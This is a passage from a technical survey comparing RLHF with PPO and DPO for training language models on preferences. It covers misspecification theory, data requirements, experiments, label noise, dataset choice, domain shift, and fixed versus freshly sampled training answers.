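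Some of this advantage comes from extra information. Online DPO gets true labels for its new answers, while the reward model in RLHF trains once, on pairs from the reference model. The example leaves out a version of RLHF in which the developer also collects fresh labels and retrains the reward model.

When either the policy or the reward model can express more rewards than the other, either RLHF or DPO can win. In one proof, the policy can express more, yet RLHF still wins, scoring 0.729 against 0.667 for DPO. The reward model has only one possible setting, which ranks B below C although B is one of the two best answers, but this setting happens to push the policy in a useful direction. In another proof, the reward model can express more, but it exaggerates the true rewards and pushes a restricted policy too far, so RLHF loses by about five millionths of a point. These examples prove that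 the ranking can change, but they don't show how often it would.

Shi and colleagues draw one principle from all the cases. RLHF produces the best available policy for its learned reward, and DPO produces the best available policy for its implicit reward, so the winner is the method whose reward leads to the better policy. That reward isn't always the more accurate one, since the reward model that ranked B last was inaccurate but still led to the better policy.

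### Why the policy has the harder target

A reward model needs to score only complete answers. A policy writes one token at a time, and each probability has to reflect everything that might follow. Shi and colleagues express this with a function $q^*$, the value of choosing a token given the text so far. For the last token, $q^*$ is simply the reward of the finished answer. For any earlier token $y_t$, it is

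$$q^*(y_t) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}} \left[ e^{\,q^*(s)/\beta} \right]$$

where $s$ is the next token and the average follows the reference model's probabilities. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each token by $e^{q^*/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose β is 1 and the student's reply to the professor can begin in two ways. After the first opening, the reference model is equally likely to finish with a reward of 2 or a reward of 0. After the second, every ending has a reward of 1. Both openings have the same average reward, but $q^*$ is 1.43 for the first and 1 for the second, because the policy can learn to favor the better ending. If the reference model reached the reward of 2 only 10% of the time, $q^*$ for the first opening would fall to 0.49, and the second would be the better choice. This would change the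 policy's target, which depends on the reference model's probabilities as well as the reward, but not the reward model's target, since each finished reply would be as good as before.

Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy is more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size. If they are right, the case that favours RLHF should be more common than the one that favours DPO. Their conclusion rests on a plausible argument about complexity rather than a measurement. It may be weaker for a large pretrained model, which may already encode much of what it needs to predict how an answer will continue.

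### The two-token example

Even when both models can represent their targets, a harder target may take more data to learn. Shi and colleagues prove this for answers that consist of only two tokens, $a$ and then $b$. The model describes each token by $d$ numerical features, written $\psi(a)$ and $\psi(b)$, and the true reward is

$$r^*(a, b) = \beta \left( w_{\text{sparse}} \cdot \psi(a) + \big[\, \psi_1(b) + w_{\text{dense}} \cdot \psi(a) \,\big] \right)$$

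Only $k$ of the $d$ weights in $w_{\text{sparse}}$ are nonzero, while $w_{\text{dense}}$ may use all $d$ features. The whole quantity in square brackets is an input feature for the second token, and both methods start with the correct weight on it. The reward model therefore gets the dense part from its input and has to learn only the $k$ nonzero weights in $w_{\text{sparse}}$.

The policy can't use the bracket in the same way. The first token $a$ is already fixed when the policy chooses $b$, so $w_{\text{dense}} \cdot \psi(a)$ is the same for every $b$ and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The dense part can affect the policy only through the choice of $a$. The correct weights for that choice are $w_{\text{sparse}} + w_{\text{dense}}$, and nearly all $d$ of them may be non-zero.

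The error below is the squared difference between the true and estimated reward gaps, averaged over the $n$ pairs in the dataset. The last column uses $d = 1{,}000$, $k = 10$ and about 7 million pairs, and ignores constant factors.

| Method | Order of the error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learning, with at most $k$ non-zero weights | $k \log d / n$ | 0.00001 |
| Reward learning, with a penalty on the size of the weights | $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$ | 0.003 |
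| DPO | $d / n$ | 0.00014 |

DPO's error is larger than that of the first kind of reward learning by a factor of $d / (k \log d)$, which is about 14 here. Shi and colleagues also prove that no method of fitting the DPO policy can achieve an error below order $d/n$ on every problem of this kind.

The conditions are strict. The lower bound requires $n$ to be of order $d^2 \log d$, which gives the 7 million pairs, while HH-RLHF has about 170,000. The proof also assumes that both tokens in every recorded answer are the same, that the reference model's choice of second token doesn't depend on the first, and that the data cover all directions in the feature space about equally. The proof doesn't extend to three or more tokens, although Shi and colleagues expect the intuition to hold there.

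The reward learner that achieves the small error is also impractical. Finding the best 10 features out of 1,000 by brute force would require checking about $10^{23}$ combinations, and the ordinary reward-model loss doesn't limit the number of non-zero weights. Penalising the size of the weights is practical, but in the table this method has a worse guarantee than DPO. Its guarantee is better than $d/n$ only below about 14,000 pairs, and the lower bound for DPO requires far more pairs than that. The practical method may do better than its guarantee, but the theorem doesn't prove that it beats DPO.

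The factor of 14 also depends on how sparse real preferences are. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier measurement in which an effective reward model used between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features, whereas $k = 10$ out of 1,000 is 1%. At the measured levels, with $d$ still at 1,000, the factor drops to between about 2 and 3.5. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 10$, the bounds guarantee that RLHF produces a better final policy only between roughly 7 and 14 million pairs, again ignoring constants.

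### Experiments with GPT-2

Shi and colleagues tested the four cases on GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters, using the SafeRLHF dataset. They used an existing model that scores harmlessness as the true reward. Each run used 10,000 prompts for training and 2,000 for evaluation, and was repeated with three random seeds.

Shi and colleagues deliberately made the models weak or strong. They used the true scorer itself as RLHF's strong reward model. For the weak one, they trained only the last block of the network and a new output layer. The strong policy could adjust all its parameters, while the weak one had the first half of its blocks frozen. RLHF did better when only the policy was weak, and online DPO did better when only the reward model was weak. Online DPO also did better when both were weak, which they attribute to an especially weak reward model. When both were strong, the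 methods performed similarly for small rewards, but RLHF did better as they scaled the rewards up from 0.4 to 4. This matches the prediction that online DPO's gradient drifts away from the RLHF objective when rewards are large.

The results agree with the theory, but the design made agreement likely. Online DPO trained on exact preference probabilities from the true scorer in every condition. With a weak reward model, the experiment therefore compared a method that had perfect information with one that had only an imperfect estimate of those preferences. In a real project, both methods would learn from the same limited labels. The RLHF side also used a simpler regression loss instead of PPO. This loss matches differences in implicit reward to differences in the reward model's scores. Shi and colleagues chose it for stability and report that they did little tuning. They also didn't check whether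 the fully trainable GPT-2 could represent the best policy, so "strong" here means only "stronger than the frozen version".

In a separate experiment related to the two-token theorem, an ordinary reward model ranked answers more accurately than DPO's implicit reward as the number of pairs fell from 9,000 to 1,000. This supports the general claim that reward models need less data, but it doesn't show that sparsity is the reason.

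### Other accounts of the gap

An earlier analysis suggests DPO does better when data are plentiful. In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) studied rewards and policy log-probabilities that are linear in $d$ features, the latter up to rescaling. As Shi and colleagues summarise the bounds, when the reward model can represent the true reward, the statistical error from $n$ preference pairs is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ for RLHF and $d/(\beta n)$ for DPO. DPO's error is larger at first but shrinks faster. Ignoring constants, it becomes smaller than RLHF's once $n$ exceeds $d/\beta^2$. With 1,000 features, this threshold is 100,000 pairs at β = 0.1 and 10 million at β = 0.01.

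This result and the two-token theorem seem to conflict because the two analyses measure different things. Nika and colleagues measure the policy's reward without subtracting the KL penalty, which adds a further error to both methods because both train with that penalty. They also don't assume that the reward is sparse. Shi and colleagues note that if the reward model and the policy use the same features of the whole answer, the two methods estimate the same weights and need the same amount of data. The gap they find between the methods appears only when the policy builds its answer token by token. When the reward model cannot represent the true reward, Nika and colleagues find that its approximation error adds to RLHF's loss, while DPO has a different extra error that comes from the best policy under the KL penalty. This broadly agrees with the four cases, in which a weak reward model harms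 only RLHF.

*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) reaches a harsher conclusion about DPO with a weak policy. It proves that DPO picks the implicit reward that comes closest to reproducing the true preferences, weighting each pair of answers by how often it appears in the data. The weights don't matter if the policy can express the true reward, but otherwise the result depends on which answers the developers happened to compare.

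Their example uses the same restricted policy as the three-answer example above, but the true rewards are 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. Suppose β is 1 and nearly all the pairs compare A with C. A is better than C, so DPO raises the probability of A, and this lowers the probability of B, the best answer. The policy then produces A 67% of the time, B 9% and C 24%. Its average reward is 0.85, down from the reference model's 1. If nearly all the pairs compared A with B instead, DPO would raise B to 51%, and the average reward would rise to 1.2.

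RLHF with an accurate reward model can't have a lower average reward than the reference model. The reference model is one of the available policies and has no KL penalty, so any policy that scores at least as high on the objective must also have at least as high an average reward. DPO has no such guarantee. In the example of Shi and colleagues, DPO only matched the reference model, but Gopalan and colleagues point out that this depended on an unusually symmetrical reward. Their own example also differs from the failure that Xu and colleagues proved, which requires answers to be missing from the data, because it has unlimited data and a reference model that produces every answer.

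The general analysis in Gopalan and colleagues assumes a large β, which keeps the policy very close to the reference model. Ivison and colleagues used β = 0.01, so the analysis may not apply to runs like theirs. Gopalan and colleagues also propose a fix, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable correction for each training answer to account for the part of the reward that the policy can't represent. Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% of the questions on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam benchmark, before training on UltraFeedback, 27.1% after training with DPO, and 39.3% after training with AuxDPO. Gopalan and colleagues didn't run RLHF, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the correction recovers the policy that RLHF would have found.

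In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) explain RLHF's advantage without assuming that the reward model or the policy is too weak. They first prove that RLHF and DPO reach the same optimum when the two models can express the same rewards, a result that Shi and colleagues extend. To test the methods under those conditions, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, starting the reward model from the same SFT checkpoint as offline DPO and training it on the same preference pairs. They then sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst. This online DPO still beat offline DPO by a roughly constant 10 to 12 points of win rate, however much of the preference data they used.

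Swamy and colleagues argue that RLHF can beat DPO because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A reward model may need few examples to learn a simple rule for what makes a good summary, and reinforcement learning can then train the policy to write summaries that satisfy it. RLHF in effect searches only among policies that are best for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches among all policies. In support of this, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy.

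The theory predicts that online DPO's advantage should disappear when checking a summary is no easier than writing one. Two experiments tested this. The first asked for two-word summaries, which take little planning, and online DPO improved the win rate by about 1 point at most. The second scored summaries by ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words match a human-written summary in the same order. A reward model would need to know the human summary to compute that score, and a model that knew it could simply write it out. Online DPO brought no improvement in this experiment, even though a small gain from further offline training showed that there was still room to improve.

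Both tests came out as predicted, which is better evidence than an explanation fitted afterwards. But the results could have other explanations. Two-word summaries may limit how much one policy can beat another. A reward model without access to the human summary may also be inaccurate, and training on inaccurate scores would bring no improvement under almost any theory.

These researchers agree that the methods tie under ideal conditions, and all except Nika and colleagues attribute DPO's losses mostly to the difficulty of the policy's target. They disagree about whether more data would help. According to Swamy and colleagues, the gap should vanish with unlimited preference pairs. Shi and colleagues and Gopalan and colleagues find that it can remain even then if the policy is too weak. The constant gap of 10 to 12 points doesn't settle this, because Swamy and colleagues think that even their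 whole dataset is far too small to determine the best policy.

The accounts also use online DPO differently. Swamy and colleagues use it as a stand-in for RLHF and label its new answers with a learned reward model. Shi and colleagues treat it as a competitor to RLHF and label its new answers with the true preferences, so a result about one version may not carry over to the other.

### Sorting earlier results into the cases

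Shi et al. argue that their theory explains several earlier comparisons of PPO and DPO. They attribute PPO's wins in Xu et al. to a perfect reward signal, and its wins in Ivison et al. to a good reward model. They attribute DPO's win in Rafailov et al. to a weak reward model, which started from GPT-2-large and was trained for only three epochs.

The last explanation doesn't fit the evidence. In the sentiment experiment, DPO also beat the PPO runs trained on the true classifier's scores, so a weak reward model can't explain its advantage there. The four cases assume that training reaches the optimum, but those runs fell short of it. The description of Xu and colleagues' experiments is only partly right, because the reward signal was perfect on the APPS programming problems but came from a learned model on SafeRLHF.

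Shi and colleagues also cite an experiment by Swamy and colleagues as evidence that online DPO can't improve much on offline DPO when the policy is too weak. But online DPO clearly did better than offline DPO in Swamy and colleagues' ordinary summarisation experiments. The improvement disappeared only with two-word summaries and with ROUGE-L, and Swamy and colleagues don't attribute either result to a weak policy.

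The results of Ivison and colleagues are hard to fit into any one of the theory's cases. PPO did better on coding and DPO on truthfulness, but the theory assumes a single true reward, whereas each benchmark in effect defines its own. The reward model may have been adequate for code and too weak for truthfulness, but the only evidence for this would be the results it is meant to explain.

Shi and colleagues assigned the studies to cases after the results were known, and neither they nor the researchers who ran the studies measured in advance which models were too weak to fit the preferences. The theory also allows either method to win when both the reward model and the policy are too weak, so any result would be compatible with that case, which is probably the usual one with real human preferences. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to estimate beforehand how closely each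 model can fit the preferences, for example by training reward models and policies of several sizes on a very large set of labels from a known reward. They could then predict the winner on each task before running the comparison.

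## How the choice of preference data changes the result

The theory assumes a single true reward behind every label, but the qualities that earn a preferred label differ between real datasets. Four properties of a dataset could change how RLHF and DPO compare: who or what labelled it, how varied its prompts and answers are, how many of its labels are wrong, and how close it is to the test task. Researchers have isolated label noise best, because they can flip labels in a fixed dataset. They have also changed the subject of the training data while keeping the source of the answers fixed. Variety and the choice of labeller usually change along with other properties. Most of these experiments use only DPO or train only a reward model, so they can't show which method works better with a given dataset.

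### Fourteen datasets, one algorithm

Ivison and colleagues trained their 13B SFT model with DPO on 14 sets of preference pairs. UltraFeedback appears twice below because GPT-4 gave each answer both an overall score and separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness. The last column gives the average score across six benchmark categories.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Pairs | Truthfulness | Safety | Average |
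|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, separate scores | Model | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | Model | 60,908 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | Model | 180,099 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | Web votes | 500,000 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 57.8 |
| Capybara | Model | 7,563 | 57.5 | 91.5 | 57.2 |
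| Orca Pairs | Model | 12,859 | 57.9 | 90.5 | 57.2 |
| SHP-2 | Web votes | 500,000 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 56.9 |
| PRM800k | People | 6,949 | 54.7 | 91.9 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | Model | 19,465 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 56.9 |
| No preference training (SFT) | – | – | 56.6 | 91.8 | 56.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | People | 9,686 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 56.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | People | 20,465 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
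| Chatbot Arena 2024 | People | 34,269 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 51.5 |

Ivison and colleagues ran both methods on five datasets. From the worst dataset to the best, DPO and PPO each gained 6.3 points on average, and both ranked the datasets in the same order. PPO's lead over DPO ranged from 0.1 to 1.2 points, so the choice of data mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. The averages across all the datasets span 9.5 points, more than ten times PPO's average lead of 0.7, but this comparison is less fair because it sets the gap between the two most extreme datasets against an average.

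The data also changed which method won in particular categories. These are PPO's scores minus DPO's:

| Dataset | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.2 |

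PPO's average lead of 2.3 points on safety comes entirely from Chatbot Arena. Across the other four datasets, DPO is ahead by 0.2. DPO's advantage on truthfulness disappears on UltraFeedback, the best dataset of the five, so a developer with good data would have less reason to choose DPO for truthfulness than the overall average suggests. Coding is the only task where one method, PPO, wins with every dataset, but much of its lead comes from DPO lowering the SFT model's score of 45.1. DPO reduced it to 42.4 with StackExchange and 39.0 with Nectar, while PPO scored between 45.6 and 47.7 on all five datasets.

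### What the labellers reward

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Training with DPO on its 2023 votes lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3, and training on the 2024 votes lowered it to 58.1. Instruction following improved by more than 6 points in both cases. Ivison and colleagues suggest that voters tended to prefer more toxic answers. Voters may also dislike refusals. The safety score combines a test for toxic text with a test of whether the model refuses unsafe requests, so a drop fits either explanation. Training with PPO on the same 2023 votes lowered the safety score about half as much as DPO did.

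These votes come with their own prompts and answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labeller. UltraFeedback tests the labelling scheme more cleanly. Choosing pairs by the average of GPT-4's separate scores instead of its overall score raised DPO's result from 60.3 to 61.0, a gain as large as the average gain from switching to PPO. AlpacaFarm comes closest to comparing human labellers with a model. GPT-4's labels did better by 0.7, but there were twice as many of them. HelpSteer, which also uses separate scores, matched HH-RLHF with about a seventeenth of the pairs.

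A single standard for judging answers may not suit every task. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, found that a general preference dataset improved their model very unevenly across types of task, so they gave their labellers different criteria for each of ten types. In casual chat, the better answer had to be more empathetic and interesting but didn't have to be complete or even truthful, while answers to open questions had to be both. In all ten types, labellers usually preferred the longer answer, from 56% of pairs for extracting information to 78% for summaries. Both RLHF and DPO could learn from such labels to favour longer answers.

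### Varied prompts and answers

UltraFeedback draws its prompts from several older datasets and its answers from many models, and this variety might explain its success. Ivison and colleagues tested this by training on parts of the dataset. They first grouped the answers by whether the models that wrote them were strong, middling or weak, and built 10,000 pairs from each group. DPO averaged 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5 respectively, so using stronger models brought no clear benefit. They then trained on the prompts from one source at a time. The averages ranged from 56.7 to 58.9, compared with 61.0 for the full dataset, and different sources led in different categories. But the full dataset is about three times as large as the largest of these subsets, so size could account for some of the difference.

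*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds instead that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen answers and less on the quality of the rejected ones. This may be compatible with the finding of Ivison and colleagues, because they always took the highest-scoring answer in a group as the chosen one, and the best answer from several weak models can still be good.

*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) tested the variety of answers more directly. It asked the policy for different answers to the same prompt, or sampled at a higher temperature, and then used a reward model to pick the best and worst answers for training. Greater variety didn't help by itself, but both techniques also lowered the quality of the answers, so the test didn't isolate the effect of variety.

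A model can also learn more from some prompts than from others. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) sampled five answers to each prompt and measured how much the predicted preferences between them varied. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a win rate of 36.2% on a length-corrected version of AlpacaEval when trained on the half of UltraFeedback's prompts with the most variation, compared with 34.9% for a random half and 34.8% for the half with the least variation. This effect is small next to the differences between whole datasets.

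Reward models show a similar pattern. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, selected pairs whose two answers clearly differed in content and compared them with a random sample of the same size. The selected pairs often helped a reward model with 350 million parameters but made little difference to models with a billion or more.

Newer work still studies one method at a time. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), for example, uses only DPO to compare five public datasets on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. There seems to be no published experiment that changes the variety of a dataset and then trains with both RLHF and DPO.

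### Wrong labels

The standard preference datasets contain many labeling errors. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed every label that a trained model disagreed with, 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in the Reddit summaries. DPO did better on both datasets when trained with the reversed labels. The reversals must therefore have corrected more errors than they introduced, though not every reversed label was necessarily wrong.

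Random errors should not favour either method if data are unlimited. Suppose judges prefer one answer with probability $p$, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are then flipped at random. The dataset will show a preference of

$$p' = (1 - \varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1 - p)$$

If the better answer is preferred with probability $p$ = 90% and 30% of labels are flipped, it is still preferred with probability $p'$ = 66%, but the reward gap that fits the labels shrinks from 2.2 to 0.66. DPO's implicit reward gap shrinks by the same amount because the loss is the same. In both methods, a lower β can make up for some of the shrinkage.

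The argument that DPO is more fragile than RLHF depends on limited data, which makes DPO's extra weight on misranked pairs a disadvantage. Once the policy ranks a pair correctly with a margin of 2, a correct label has a weight of 0.12 and a flipped one 0.88. If 20% of such labels are flipped, the wrong labels have more total weight than the right ones. A reward model also gives flipped labels this extra weight, but there the error changes only a score. It harms the policy only if it carries over to the new answers the policy writes, and errors on many different pairs may partly cancel out. In DPO, each step on a flipped pair directly makes the worse answer more likely.

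Gou and Nguyen (2024), in *Mixed Preference Optimization*, say that labelling errors are most likely when two answers are nearly equal in quality. In more than half of the pairs in HH-RLHF, they found that the two answers' rewards differed by less than 1, and their reward model was much less accurate on these pairs than on the rest. RLHF at least produces scores that can be used to identify doubtful pairs.

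Experiments with flipped labels mostly confirm that noise does harm, but they don't show which method it harms more. Shen and colleagues flipped labels in four datasets and trained four reward models on each. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, and their predictions moved towards 50%, as the formula implies. Their description of the datasets as "extremely noise invariant" is too generous, because a model with a best accuracy of 70% would fall to about 55% if it kept 79% of it, and guessing would score 50%.

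Trained policies also tolerate moderate noise in the preference labels. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that when fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still beat the starting model with 45% of labels wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found that, among methods that train directly on preference pairs, DPO and SimPO, a variant without a reference model, lost accuracy fastest as more labels were flipped.

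A modified loss can remove much of this weakness. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects the loss for a known rate $\varepsilon$ of flipped labels. According to its bound, noise raises the number of pairs needed by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, or about 2.8 when 20% of labels are flipped. The same correction works for a reward model. The paper's experiment on film-review sentiment is one of the few that test both methods with noisy labels. It compares corrected DPO with ordinary DPO, and corrected PPO with ordinary PPO.

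*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (October 2026) introduces a method that gives less weight to labels estimated to be unreliable and doesn't require the rate of flipped labels as an input. With 10%, 20% and 30% of labels flipped, its policies won 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1% of comparisons with ordinary DPO trained on clean labels. More noise should not make a policy better, so the method probably has some benefit besides reducing the influence of flipped labels. The result still suggests that the weakness lies in DPO's standard loss, and that one can train directly on noisy pairs without much drop in performance.

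### Mediocre answers and near-ties

A label can be correct even when both answers are poor. Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* by training a policy of 160 million parameters with both DPO and RLHF with PPO. A larger reward model supplied the labels and scored the final policies, so every label was correct by the standard of the test. For the high-quality dataset, the SFT model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The best became the chosen answer, and the rejected answer was picked at random from the other 15. The mixed dataset replaced half of these pairs with pairs for which the model wrote only two answers, and the better one became the chosen answer.

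Over five runs, DPO did worse on the mixed data than on the high-quality data, while RLHF did about equally well on both. RLHF was more stable, but its overall reward was only comparable to DPO's.

Morimura and colleagues attribute the difference to how DPO treats chosen answers. DPO raises the probability of a chosen answer even if the policy could already write a better one, and since probabilities add up to one, better answers become less likely. Lowering the probability of a good rejected answer does less harm, because many other good answers remain. RLHF uses a mediocre chosen answer only to learn what makes it better than the rejected one, and the policy can then improve on both.

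The design doesn't fully isolate quality, though. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the best of 16 answers would be about 1.8 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.6 for the better of two. But the gap between the chosen and rejected answers would also widen, from about 1.1 to 1.9. Losing these clearer contrasts, as well as the better answers, may have hurt DPO.

Morimura and colleagues' remedy is to drop a pair whenever a reward model scores the policy's own answer higher than the chosen one. On a mixture of original HH-RLHF answers and answers from the SFT model, this raised DPO's win rate over SFT from 54% to 63% for helpfulness and from 89% to 94% for harmlessness. The method still trains with DPO's loss but gives up one of DPO's main conveniences, which is not needing a reward model.

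Gou and Nguyen studied how the gap in reward between the two answers in a pair affects training. They had a Llama 2 7B model write two new answers to each of about 80,000 prompts from HH-RLHF and scored them with a reward model. The easy set was the 20,000 pairs whose scores differed by more than 2. DPO reached an average reward of 1.907 when trained on the easy set alone and 1.859 when trained on all 80,000 pairs. PPO did better with all the prompts than with either the easy or the hard ones alone.

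The difference of 0.048 for DPO is tiny, and Gou and Nguyen give no measure of variation between runs. Still, the lack of any benefit from 60,000 extra pairs is surprising. It may be because DPO uses only which answer won, not by how much, so it pushes two nearly equal answers apart as strongly as two very different ones. Wrong labels are a less likely explanation, because the same reward model labelled the pairs and scored the results.

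PPO's gain from more data isn't directly comparable to DPO's, since PPO used only the prompts from each set and not the labels on the hard pairs. The scoring also favours PPO, because it uses the same reward model that PPO trains to maximise. Gou and Nguyen's own method trains with DPO on the easy pairs and then with PPO on the hard prompts, using the DPO policy as the reference model. With GPT-4 as the judge, its answers beat those of ordinary PPO by 38.6% to 22.4% on HH-RLHF.

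### Distance from the test task

Preference data on the subject being tested don't always improve a model's score. StackExchange contains many programming questions, yet in Ivison and colleagues' experiments, DPO on its 500,000 pairs lowered the coding score from 45.1 to 39.6. They measured truthfulness with the TruthfulQA benchmark, but training on 811 UltraFeedback pairs built on TruthfulQA prompts left the score slightly below the SFT model's.

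RLHF can also target a task through the unlabelled prompts used in its second stage. With a 70B reward model and prompts from the GSM8K training set, PPO raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 46% to 62%. But this advantage over DPO is narrow in scope. With a 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback, PPO gave worse results with mathematics prompts than with UltraFeedback prompts. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to the general mix didn't improve overall performance, and with Llama 3 8B it cut the average score from 65.8 to 58.9.

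Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, compared more methods on this question than any other study here. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B with SFT and five preference methods: PPO, GRPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from single answers marked as good or bad, and ORPO adds a preference term to SFT and needs no reference model. They trained each model on one domain and tested it on another, moving from Reddit summaries to news summaries, from engineering questions to cooking questions, or from prompts about cybercrime to prompts about violence.

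For summaries and questions, GPT-5-nano compared each answer with a reference answer from the dataset. The table shows win rates for Llama's summaries. "Teacher-made" means that a larger model wrote the chosen answers for news articles, and the original summaries were the rejected ones. SFT used only the chosen answers.

| Method | Training data | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Reddit | 59.6% | 36.1% |
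| DPO | Reddit | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| GRPO | Reddit | 62.6% | 58.8% |
| PPO | Reddit | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| SFT | Teacher-made news | 95.7% | 83.4% |
| DPO | Teacher-made news | 95.8% | 78.5% |
| KTO | Teacher-made news | 95.4% | 83.0% |
| ORPO | Teacher-made news | 96.8% | 82.4% |

DPO's win rate is much higher than GRPO's on Reddit and almost the same on news, so these figures give no reason to prefer GRPO for either kind of summary. Karouzos and colleagues nevertheless conclude that DPO specialises too much in its training domain, because its win rate falls by 32 points from Reddit to news while GRPO's falls by 4. DPO's fall is larger because its Reddit score is so much higher. PPO's apparent success in moving to news is also doubtful, because on Reddit it scored below the SFT model it started from, which they attribute partly to unstable training.

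The ranking of the methods changes with the task and the model. On cooking questions, OLMo had its highest win rate (68.5%) with PPO and teacher-made data, whereas Llama did about equally well with SFT (76.0%) and DPO (75.5%) on such data. On prompts about violence, 76.5% of OLMo's answers were safe after KTO without SFT or teacher-made data, compared with 58.1% after DPO under the same conditions. Teacher-made data and SFT raised OLMo's share of safe answers to 95.6%, but adding DPO then reduced it to 63.1%. KTO and ORPO caused no such drop, and neither did DPO on Llama.

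The data often mattered more than the method. After GRPO, 39.5% of Llama's answers about violence were safe when the reward model was trained on the cybercrime pairs, and 95.6% were safe when it was trained on teacher-made pairs.

The teacher-made data could help because the teacher writes well or because the examples come from the right domain. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by having the teacher write Reddit summaries too. DPO on those summaries raised the win rate on news from 58.1% to 62.9%, while DPO on teacher-made news summaries raised it to 78.5%, so most of the gain came from the domain. A tenth of the teacher-made news data worked almost as well as all of it. The win rates probably overstate the benefit, though, because the pairs train the model to prefer the teacher's style to that of the reference summaries, and the judge then compares the model's output with reference summaries.

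The higher scores came with more uniform writing. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each text and calculated how much they differed in meaning, where 0 means no difference. Llama's diversity score was 0.46 after SFT on Reddit and 0.24 after DPO. With teacher-made data, the scores for DPO, KTO and ORPO fell to between 0.07 and 0.08. About 10% of the summaries followed one template that began "The article discusses", close to the teacher's rate and far above the 0.2% in human summaries. The judge received one summary at a time, so it could not detect the repetition. PPO and GRPO kept more variety with the same teacher-made data, scoring 0.22 and 0.25, possibly because they trained the model on its own answers and used the teacher's answers only through the reward model.

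## Fixed data and freshly sampled answers

Much of RLHF's advantage over DPO may come from its training data rather than its loss or reward model. RLHF trains on new answers sampled from the policy, while DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs. DPO's loss depends only on the two answers in each pair, so any other answer can become more likely without raising the loss. In RLHF, the policy starts to produce such an answer once it becomes likely, and the reward model then scores it and a KL penalty applies.

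### An answer outside the data

Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a prompt that has three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third. The dataset contains a single pair, in which the first answer beats the second. If the policy gives these two answers probabilities $a$ and $b$, DPO's loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\right)$$

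The third answer's probability doesn't appear in the formula. The loss falls to its minimum of zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a$ is positive, so a policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 has the same loss as one that always gives the first answer. RLHF can't produce that policy, because the reference model never gives the third answer, and putting any probability on it makes the KL penalty infinite. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that every policy RLHF can produce from a dataset also minimises DPO's loss on it, but that some policies that minimise DPO's loss can't come from RLHF.

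The example assumes that judges always prefer the first answer, but its conclusion also holds when the labels are noisy. Suppose judges prefer the first answer 73% of the time and β is 1. DPO's loss is then lowest when the first answer is 2.7 times as likely as the second, whatever the total probability of these two known answers. Probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and 0 satisfy this, but so do 0.073, 0.027 and 0.9.

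Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, object that a perfectly consistent preference implies an infinite reward gap. They prove that DPO can fail even when the gap is finite and its implicit rewards are nearly correct for every answer the reference model gives. Suppose β is 0.1 and the implicit rewards of the two known answers are both 0.1 too low. The error doesn't change the gap between them, so the loss stays the same. But each answer has 37% of its ideal probability, and the other 63% can go to the third answer.

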